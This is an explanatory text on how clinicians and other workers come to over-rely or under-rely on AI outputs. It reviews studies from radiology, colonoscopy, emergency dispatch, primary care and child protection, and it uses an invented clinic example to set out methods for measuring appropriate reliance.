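In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation published in October 2026, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report included an AI estimate of the cancer risk and an interpretation, either in line with expert opinion or deliberately wrong. The simulation separated two linked decisions by having the residents classify each case and then recommend what to do next.

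| Residents and decision | Correct with a right estimate | Correct with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, classification | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage, next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced, classification | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced, next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For early-stage residents, a wrong AI estimate harmed recommendations more than classifications. The effect was worst for malignant cases, where correct recommendations fell from 92% to 48%. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that the AI can lead trainees to make a poor decision about a lesion even when they identify it correctly. Measuring only classifications would therefore underestimate the harm.

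The experiment doesn't establish that errors passed from the first decision to the second, because the researchers scored the two separately and the residents could see the wrong estimate during both. The residents also read descriptions instead of images. But the study supports tracing each output to every decision it can affect.

### Losing the skill to check

The causes so far can take effect in a single afternoon, but over-reliance can also develop slowly. People who stop doing a task may lose the skill they need to judge whether it was done well. After two years of reading doses in drafts instead of recalling them or looking them up, the doctor may no longer notice an odd dose.

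The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect polyps. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed before the AI was introduced with 648 performed afterwards, all without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

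This was an observational study, and Scimex reports that the researchers stressed the limits of that design. Something else that changed over the same period could explain the fall, and the colonoscopies that doctors still performed without AI may have differed from those for which they used it. The Decoder notes that the study covered only one AI system and only very experienced doctors.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced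 doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

The results conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Their trial also does not rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp, relative to before the AI, is 0.76 to 1.12. This overlaps with the Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89, although the studies counted different things.

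The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because they were still learning, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Learning could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors may simply have improved with time.

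Skill loss is therefore a risk to watch for, though the evidence is mixed. Neither colonoscopy study measured whether doctors accepted more wrong AI outputs, which is what matters for over-reliance. An analyst can still mark the steps at risk, which are those that doctors no longer do themselves because of the software, such as looking up a dose.

### Is it unreasonable not to check?

Some of this behaviour is sensible, because checking takes time, most outputs are right, and a doctor who verified everything would answer fewer patients. Checking for a particular error is worthwhile when *e* × *d* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *e* is the share of outputs with that error, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, *h* is the harm that catching it prevents, and *c* is the value of the time the check takes.

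Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. Harm is also measured in minutes so that it can be compared with checking time, though this is a crude way to measure a patient's injury.

| What the doctor checks for | Drafts with the error | Harm from each | Average saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unanswered question | 17 in 100 | 4 minutes | 0.54 minutes |
| A wrong dose | 4 in 100 | 600 minutes | 19.2 minutes |
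| A wrong dose, after a large improvement | 1 in 1,000 | 600 minutes | 0.48 minutes |

Given these figures, the doctor can reasonably stop checking for unanswered questions, even though they are the most common fault, because patients can write back. At the current error rate, she should still check doses. If fewer than one in 480 drafts contained a wrong dose, that check would no longer be worth the minute it takes. Skipping it would then be a sound policy, even though she would occasionally accept a wrong dose.

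The calculation depends on whether the doctor counts harm to the patient or only her own time. Suppose a wrong dose takes her only ten minutes to correct, and the patient bears the rest of the harm. If she counts only her own time, a check saves 0.32 minutes on average and takes one minute, so skipping it looks rational at an error rate that is plainly unsafe. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in their literature review *Overreliance on AI*, observe that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. A clinic that relies on the doctor's check as that defence should not leave her to decide whether it is worth her time.

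She also needs to know the error rate, which she can't judge well from her own experience because the less she checks, the fewer errors she sees. To show with 95% confidence that wrong doses occur in fewer than one draft in 480, someone would have to check about 1,440 drafts carefully and find no wrong doses. A clinic could do that by pooling a sample of drafts from all its doctors, and could repeat the check after each update and separately for high-risk groups such as children. A doctor who has had no complaints since spring has much weaker grounds for not checking doses.

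## How under-reliance arises

The doctor relies too little on the urgency flag, though she relies too much on the drafts. In the invented figures used earlier, 90 of every 100 flags were right, yet she left 35 of those 90 messages in the ordinary queue. A general dislike of AI doesn't explain this well, since people who reject good advice often accept bad advice from the same source. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a group of mostly nurses accepted 50% of incorrect recommendations and rejected about 16% of correct ones, counting 26 unrecorded decisions as rejections.

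### An early mistake

People sometimes avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it forecasts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated this in 2015 and called it algorithm aversion. Many users of a good component will see an early mistake by chance. If a component's flags are right 90% of the time, about 41% of the doctors using it will get at least one wrong flag among their first five. A doctor who then gives up on the component also stops seeing the outputs that might change her mind.

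Seeing an AI make mistakes doesn't always put people off its advice. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reviews later studies and concludes that resistance to AI advice is "neither universal nor stable". In those studies, aversion depended on the task, the user's expertise and expectations, and how much control the user had. In the study of nurses, 25 of 34 participants in one series of cases and 28 of 34 in the other accepted a correct recommendation that followed incorrect ones, though some may have done so because they hadn't noticed the errors.

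Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. This suggests that letting the doctor edit her drafts should make her more willing to use them. But editing also makes her spend time on the software's mistakes. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested how giving feedback affects people's opinion of a system.

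In their first experiment, 107 people reviewed software that located faces in photographs with a constant 80% accuracy. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew boxes thought the software had changed more for the worse. The abstract also reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. An earlier study by the same researchers found both effects, but the new experiment isn't an independent replication because it reused some of that study's data.

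The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants gave feedback by editing the list of words behind each classification, but this had no significant effect. People in every group thought the software was improving, although its accuracy stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting obvious errors makes them memorable, while adjusting something partly subjective feels more like shaping the system. They acknowledge that no single experiment varied subjectivity. They also measured opinions of the software, not whether people followed it. If their explanation is right, a doctor who spends her day fixing doses may come to think less of the drafts than one who mostly adjusts their tone.

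### Confidence in one's own judgement

In Lee and Moray's 1994 experiment, operators left automation unused when they trusted themselves more. This makes sense if people accurately judge both their own performance and the automation's. Suppose the flag is right 90% of the time and the doctor, going by a message's subject line, is right 75% of the time. If she believes she is right 95% of the time, she will overrule the flag even if she knows its exact accuracy. Information about the flag's accuracy wouldn't help her, but a record of her own results might.

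Experts may be especially prone to under-reliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experts tended to discount even superior advice, while novices tended to follow poor advice. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that tutors under-relied on correct AI suggestions more than members of the public did in three of the conditions it compared, but not when the AI gave its reasoning as text.

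However, a high rejection rate doesn't prove overconfidence. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded what ear specialists and trainees did when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

| Clinicians | Disagreements | Rejected the AI | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 (47%) |
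| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 (17%) |

Professors rejected the AI's advice most often, but junior residents had the worst results when they rejected it. The numbers are small, and a wrong final diagnosis doesn't prove that the AI was right, since the doctor and the AI could both be wrong. Even so, a clinic that tried to reduce resistance only among its senior doctors would overlook the junior residents, whose rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis 40 times.

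### False alarms and silence

People can trust a warning system in two ways. Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, used "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance", in a narrower sense than usual, for relaxing when there is no alarm. False alarms mainly give people a reason to stop complying, and missed events give them a reason to stop relaxing.

For the doctor, these are separate contact points (steps 1.1 and 1.2), and the cut-off for flags affects them in opposite ways. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are urgent.

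| Cut-off | Flags | Urgent messages with a flag | Urgent messages without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 110 | 19 (17% of flags) | 1 in 890 |
| High | 20 | 14 (70% of flags) | 6 in 980 |

With the low cut-off, most flags are false, so she may start ignoring them and miss some of the 19 urgent messages. Unflagged messages, however, are very unlikely to be urgent. If she still skims all 890 of them at 20 seconds each, she spends almost five hours to find one urgent message. With the high cut-off, she should open flagged messages at once but has more reason to keep skimming the rest. A single question about her trust in "the flag" would not separate her trust that flagged messages are urgent from her trust that unflagged ones are not.

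Ignoring an alarm that is usually false can be reasonable when responding takes a lot of time or effort. But opening a flagged message takes the doctor only a few seconds, so even a flag that is right 17% of the time is worth following.

### Alerts during emergency calls

Responding to an alarm can take far more resources when the response is an ambulance. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. A model analysed each call live and estimated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system either showed the dispatcher an alert or only recorded it.

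The model detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests among the calls it processed, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. The trial's main comparison covered 654 confirmed arrests for which the model produced an alert.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

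The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.15), and dispatchers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes from the start of the call to recognise an arrest. Blomberg and colleagues infer that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and think in hindsight that the dispatchers should have had more training. The trial did not record the dispatchers' reasons. One plausible reason is that about 82% of the alerts were false. Another is that the tool did not explain how it reached its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out.

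The alerts also had little room to improve recognition. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without seeing an alert, because the model mostly flagged arrests they could recognise themselves. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 10 percentage points, but the alerts could have added at most 9.5, even if dispatchers had obeyed every one. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

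Because of under-reliance, dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests with an alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that obeying every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 ambulances for each additional arrest. That might be worthwhile, since the patient will probably die without help, but it depends on who else needs the ambulances, and a dispatcher can't settle that question during a call.

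*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) cites this trial as one of the few real-world evaluations of medical AI. These evaluations generally show smaller improvements from people and AI working together than studies of past data had suggested.

### Advice that arrives too late

People can easily ignore good advice if they have already made the decision. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the tool AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and co-wrote it.

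The first version ran only when a clinician clicked a button, which happened in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found many in which the clinician had not acted on correct, usable feedback. The next version ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red result. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then leave their decision unchanged.

At first, 35–40% of visits with Penda clinicians who could see the software's alerts ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as for colleagues whose alerts were recorded but not shown. The company reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally high quality. By watching clinicians work, it found that the system had become too slow for feedback to arrive in time. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines. Earlier tests had shown that once clinicians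 had explained a plan to a patient, they found it uncomfortable to take it back.

Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% among clinicians who saw no alerts. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% less common with the tool than without it, which could be due to chance. In the main study period, they were 13% less common. Because Penda changed several things at once, it is unclear from the study how much of the improvement came from better timing.

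Some of the ignored alerts were probably wrong. Independent physicians found no treatment error in 32% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, although two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed. They found an error in the other 68%, compared with 34% of visits that ended green. Other alerts were reasonable but impractical, such as early alerts that required more detailed histories than clinicians there normally took. Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts rewards them for resolving even the wrong ones, so it could turn under-reliance into over-reliance.

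An output is on time for the doctor only if it appears before she makes her decision. A flag that arrives after she has sorted her inbox is late, even if it took only a minute to generate.

### Blame for following a machine

A person may reject advice because following it and being wrong would look worse than making their own mistake. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a* and a doctor with probability *s*, and that she expects *b* times as much blame for an error she took from the AI as for one of her own. To minimise blame, she should follow the AI only if (1 − *a*) × *b* is less than 1 − *s*. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 85% of the time, she will reject its advice once *b* exceeds 1.5, even if she knows it is more accurate than she is.

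*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) offers some evidence that workers rely less on AI when they are concerned about their image. The difference between the treatment and control groups was equivalent to overruling 14% of the AI recommendations that the control group accepted. These workers risked their image, not a lawsuit, so the result can't show how doctors respond to legal liability. Liability could also encourage reliance, because a log showing that the doctor dismissed a correct flag would look bad if the patient was later harmed. To find out whether liability makes a doctor rely on the AI more or less, the clinic can ask what she thinks would happen to her if a patient came to harm after she followed it, and after she dismissed it.

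### What the doctor knows and the software doesn't

Some rejections of AI output look like under-reliance but are based on information the software lacks. For example, a doctor may ignore a flag on a message about chest pain because the patient's daughter called from the hospital ten minutes earlier.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a child protection algorithm in a randomised trial with 4,681 participants. Teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For some families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted, from past records, whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The workers also had the new allegation, which the score did not reflect.

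Children in cases where workers could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often, and the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Their notes suggest that the score helped them concentrate on other information, such as recent changes in the family. An analyst who counted every uninvestigated high score as under-reliance would have reported a failure, even though children fared better when workers had the score.

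Workers could also believe the score, which predicted a child's risk, and still decide not to investigate, because another investigation does not always help a child at high risk. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the algorithm strictly would have produced worse results, but this estimate depends on their modelling because they could not legally or practically include a group in which the algorithm decided alone.

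Extra knowledge doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations and describes a study in which only some judges outperformed the recommendations.

### Accepting an output and redoing the work

Under-reliance can also go unnoticed when users accept the AI's output. The doctor might open the summary, ignore it, read the full record for five minutes and then mark the summary as reviewed. She might work out a reply herself, find that the draft matches it and click "send". The clinic's log would record both outputs as accepted, although neither had saved her any work.

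When a clinician reviews messages drafted by AI, her re-checking becomes under-reliance if she does the whole task as if the draft weren't there, when a quicker check would have been enough. A brief check of a dose can be worth the time even when the draft turns out to be right. Under-reliance typically arises when she must use a component she doesn't trust, or one whose output she can't check in parts. An observer may notice that she takes as long over each message as she did before the clinic bought the software, but that alone isn't conclusive, because long drafts also take time to read.

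*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement with an AI doesn't show how its advice influenced a person's behaviour. The Danish trial illustrates this. If the emergency service had logged only the calls with visible alerts, it would have seen dispatchers agree with 93% of the correct ones and might have concluded that they relied on the tool. But when the alerts were hidden, dispatchers still "agreed" with 90.5% of the correct ones, and almost as quickly, so showing the alerts had changed very little.

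### Telling under-reliance from justified rejection

A log of rejections includes both correct rejections and under-reliance, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls corrective and detrimental overriding, respectively. The proportions can vary widely. In the ear study, only 32% of rejections led to a correct diagnosis. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which most rejections were correct. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms after a first reading by either AI or another radiologist. Of the 206 positive first readings they dismissed, 193 were false alarms and 13 were cancers. Their odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Their suspicion of the AI was mostly useful, though a missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm.

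To separate the two kinds of rejection, the clinic first needs someone to determine which outputs were right, preferably without knowing what the doctor did. The reviewer also needs the information the doctor had. Otherwise, they will mark the flag on the chest-pain message as correct and count her sensible decision to ignore it as a mistake.

The clinic can then compare the outputs she rejected with those she accepted. If she is telling right from wrong, errors should be much more common among the rejected ones. The invented figures used earlier give this result:

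| Component | Wrong among those she accepted | Wrong among those she rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency flag | 5 of 60 (8%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |
| Draft reply | 27 of 95 (28%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

She rejects few drafts, usually with good reason. Her rejections of flags are hardly better than chance, which suggests she is reacting to something other than whether the flag is right, perhaps a memory of past false alarms. You can't learn this from her own stories, because a doctor who ignored all 100 flags would still be right about ten of them, and those ten might be the ones she remembers.

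## Measuring reliance at a single contact point

The doctor's agreement with a draft doesn't show that the draft changed her mind. To test whether advice changes people's minds, researchers ask for their answer before and after showing them the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses this design, taken from older research on advice between people, to define two ratios.

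### Asking before and after the advice

If every answer is either right or wrong, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can combine in eight ways. In four of these, the first answer and the advice agree. Schemmer and colleagues leave these four out because someone who agreed with the AI from the start gives no sign of having relied on it. The other four combinations give the ratios:

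- Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A low score on the first indicates under-reliance, and a low score on the second indicates over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to score 1 on both, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

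In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict on each one and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

| | No explanation | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
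| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The difference in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), and that in relative self-reliance was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That is doubtful, because people without explanations mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI advised, switching to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time. People shown highlighted words switched to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39% of the time, which suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

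Researchers therefore need to read the two ratios together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows how one can improve while the other gets worse. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A researcher who reported only the first ratio would have called the examples a success. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

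The results also depend on the test cases. The hotel-review AI was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose equal numbers of reviews that it classified correctly and incorrectly so that they had enough cases for both ratios. Participants didn't know the AI's accuracy and saw advice that was wrong half the time, so they had good reason to resist it. People might follow the same AI more readily in ordinary use.

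### Two hundred messages

Suppose the clinic tests the doctor on 200 old messages for which a panel of colleagues has agreed on the right answer. For each message, she decides whether the patient needs a visit or only written advice. She then sees the AI draft, which either offers a visit or gives advice, and decides again. When the draft matches her first decision, she keeps her answer.

| First answer and draft | Messages | Her final decision | Right in the end |
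|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 130 | Keeps her answer | 130 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the draft right | 40 | Switches in 28 | 28 |
| Only the doctor right | 20 | Keeps her answer in 8 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | | 166 |

Her relative AI reliance is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40. She is right on 150 messages (75%) alone and 166 (83%) after seeing the drafts, which are right on 170 (85%).

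She fails to take right advice 30% of the time and abandons her own right answer 60% of the time. Each kind of error affects 12 messages, because she has twice as many opportunities to make the first kind. The ratios alone could make over-reliance look like twice as big a problem, so the clinic needs the counts too. It still has to determine which set of 12 errors does more harm.

Her relative self-reliance is also very uncertain because it is based on only 20 messages, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.61. To estimate it to within 0.10, the clinic would need about 90 messages on which only she was right, so more than 900 messages in total. The clinic could pool several doctors' results, though the average might hide large differences between them.

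Not all researchers measure reliance this way. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used the two ratios and ten used an older method that counts every case, including those where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The other two labeled all eight combinations and assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision.

| Method | Right drafts she rejects | Wrong drafts she accepts |
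|---|---|---|
| Older method, all messages | 12 of 170 (7%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| The two ratios, disagreements only | 12 of 40 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

The older method includes the ten messages on which she and the draft were both wrong. It fairly describes what happened to patients, whereas the ratios measure how the drafts changed her decisions. Someone comparing two studies needs to check which method each used, since the doctor's under-reliance could be reported as 7% or 30%.

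### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

The doctor's results seem to support opposite remedies. Her own judgment differs from the draft on 60 messages. She would be right on 40 of them if she always followed the draft, but she is right on only 36, so it seems she should follow it more. Yet she accepts the draft in 60% of the disagreements where it is wrong, which suggests she should follow it less.

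Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find the same contradiction in published research. They think it arises because the usual definition of appropriate reliance combines how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it. To separate the two, they define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The doctor follows the draft in 40 of 60 disagreements (28 times when it is right and 12 when it is wrong), so her reliance level is 67%.

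They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. To apply this to the doctor, the clinic has to decide what she could have known. Suppose 36 of the disagreements concern long-standing conditions, and the draft is right in 34 of them. The other 24 concern new symptoms, and the draft is right in six.

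| How to settle the 60 disagreements | Name | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the draft | Rational baseline | 40 |
| Follow the draft on long-standing conditions and the doctor on new symptoms | Rational benchmark | 52 |
| Follow the draft 40 times, choosing those cases as well as possible | Mis-reliant benchmark | 50 |
| The doctor's own decisions | Behavioural performance | 36 |

The mis-reliant benchmark keeps the doctor's reliance level but improves her choice of cases. It follows the draft on all 36 messages about long-standing conditions and gets 34 right. To match her 40 uses of the draft, it also follows the draft on four messages about new symptoms and gets one right on average. It uses her answer for the remaining 20 and gets 15 right.

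The ideal decision-maker follows the draft in 60% of disagreements, so the doctor over-relies slightly at 67%. The reliance loss is the two right answers lost to this excess (52 − 50). The discrimination loss is the another 14 lost because she follows the draft on the wrong messages (50 − 36). Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gain available from combining the person and the AI, here 52 − 40 = 12, to get 0.17 and 1.17. The second figure is above 1 because she loses more right answers by following the draft on the wrong messages than the combination could gain.

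This largely resolves the contradiction in the clinic's case. Persuading her to follow the drafts a little less often would recover two answers at best, while helping her notice when a message concerns a new symptom could recover up to 14.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's group had suspected that explanations failed to help because they caused over-reliance. Guo's group confirmed that people followed the AI too often but found that this reduced their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers, and a study like that can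 hardly show that people and AI do better together.

This method's weak point is the choice of what the ideal decision-maker knows. If it knew which source was right for every message, which no real doctor does, it would follow the draft in exactly the 40 disagreements where the draft is right. The doctor also follows the draft 40 times, so her reliance loss would be zero and her discrimination loss would account for all 24 missed answers. Guo and colleagues used a similarly generous benchmark for their main results, then checked it against a more cautious one that groups similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. A clinic should choose its groups before looking at the results, because with enough groups it could always find a pattern the doctor supposedly missed.

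### Measuring each step of a longer task

A doctor's decision about one AI output can depend on an earlier one. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), He, Hemmer and colleagues tried to measure reliance at each step separately. They gave 233 people ten claims to check against passages from Wikipedia. Each claim combined three smaller facts, such as whether an agreement was a treaty, what its purpose was and which countries had joined it. The AI split each claim into its facts, judged each fact and combined the verdicts into overall advice, which was right for seven claims and wrong for three. Each participant did one of four versions of the task, judging every claim before and after seeing this advice.

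| What people did | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's overall advice | 0.60 | 0.73 | 71% |
| Did the same, but also saw the AI's verdict on each fact | 0.54 | 0.47 | 67% |
| Judged each fact first, then saw the advice and the verdicts | 0.48 | 0.65 | 66% |
| Did the same, but also rated how useful each passage was | 0.52 | 0.46 | 62% |

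Relative self-reliance and accuracy differed significantly between the groups, but relative AI reliance did not. Seeing the AI's verdict on each fact made people more likely to give up a right answer. On average, people in the second group switched to right advice 54% of the time and to wrong advice 53% of the time, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. People who judged each fact first were better at resisting wrong advice.

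He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading, but their results for individual claims only partly support this. Averaged over the three claims with wrong advice, about 34% of final answers were right in both the first and third groups, and about 32% in the fourth. Only the second group was clearly worse, at 24%. The estimate of each person's relative self-reliance was also very rough, because it was based on only these three claims.

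He and colleagues measured performance on individual steps as the share of facts that people judged correctly before seeing the AI's verdicts, which averaged 73%. This measures skill more than reliance, because people didn't judge the facts again after seeing those verdicts. Among people who had worked step by step, the more accurate half had higher relative AI reliance than the less accurate half (0.59 against 0.41) but almost the same relative self-reliance (0.56 against 0.55). The more accurate half may have been better at the whole task, so the comparison doesn't prove that careful work on the steps improved their reliance.

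To calculate both ratios at each contact point, the clinic would have to record the doctor's first answer, the AI output and her final answer every time. For the record summary, she could read the full record and list the facts that matter, then read the summary and revise her list. For the draft, she could choose the advice before reading the draft. She should start the draft test with a correct list of facts, because otherwise an error she took from the summary would look like misplaced reliance on the draft.

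Such detailed testing is best limited to a few important steps. The group that also had to rate every passage had the lowest accuracy of the four and reported significantly more mental effort than the others. Asking people to document their thinking at every step can therefore change the performance researchers want to measure.

### Measuring reliance during real work

Before-and-after testing works better on old messages than on incoming ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real decisions, people don't give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. People may also stick to a first answer because they have committed to it. The doctor normally sees the draft under the message, so a clinic that hid it until she answered would be measuring a different way of working.

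Another option is to hide the draft for a random selection of messages and compare her decisions with and without it, much as the Copenhagen trial did with alerts for emergency dispatchers. This shows how the drafts affect her accuracy on average, but not which individual messages she would have answered differently.

Real work also usually has no agreed right answer to compare hers with. A clinic can instead use four kinds of evidence, each with its own weaknesses.

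| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Whether she catches a known fault | She may become more alert once she knows about them |
| Expert re-review of a sample | How many accepted and rejected outputs were right | Experts may disagree, and a badly weighted sample distorts the rates |
| Override and edit rates | How often she departs from the AI | A departure can be right or wrong |
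| Review time | That she was too quick to have made a check | A long review may be an interruption or needless rework |

To plant an error, the clinic could put a wrong dose in a draft and have the software block the reply if she tries to send it. The clinic then knows the right answer without asking experts. But if one draft in five contained a planted error, she would read more carefully than usual. One in 500 would be more realistic, but at 40 messages a day it would test her only once every 12 or 13 working days. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, because a misspelt medicine may be much easier to spot than last month's dose. Planted errors test only for over-reliance. To test for under-reliance, the clinic could include drafts that experts have approved and count how many she discards.

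Expert re-review finds real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. The sample must be chosen carefully because doctors reject relatively few drafts. Suppose the doctor accepts 900 drafts and rejects 100. Experts review 90 of the accepted drafts and find faults in nine, then review 50 of the rejected drafts and find faults in 30.

| | All drafts | Reviewed | Faulty in the sample | Estimated faulty overall |
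|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| Rejected | 100 | 50 | 30 | 60 |

The experts reviewed half of the rejected drafts but only a tenth of the accepted ones, so the clinic would need to scale up both samples before combining them. It would then estimate that she accepted 90 of 150 faulty drafts, or 60%. Without scaling, it would get nine of 39, or 23%. The 60% estimate corresponds to the older method of counting, because the experts don't know what she would have decided without the draft.

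Software can record override rates automatically, but the rates don't show how good the decisions were. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI gives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven and overrides three. Overriding the three wrong ones makes all ten decisions right, while overriding three right ones leaves only four right. The override rate is 30% in both cases. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If the doctor starts overriding fewer drafts after an update, the drafts may have improved or she may have stopped checking them.

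Edit rates have the same problem, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character, while rewriting the greeting changes a whole line. The clinic should separate edits that correct a medicine or an instruction from those that adjust the tone.

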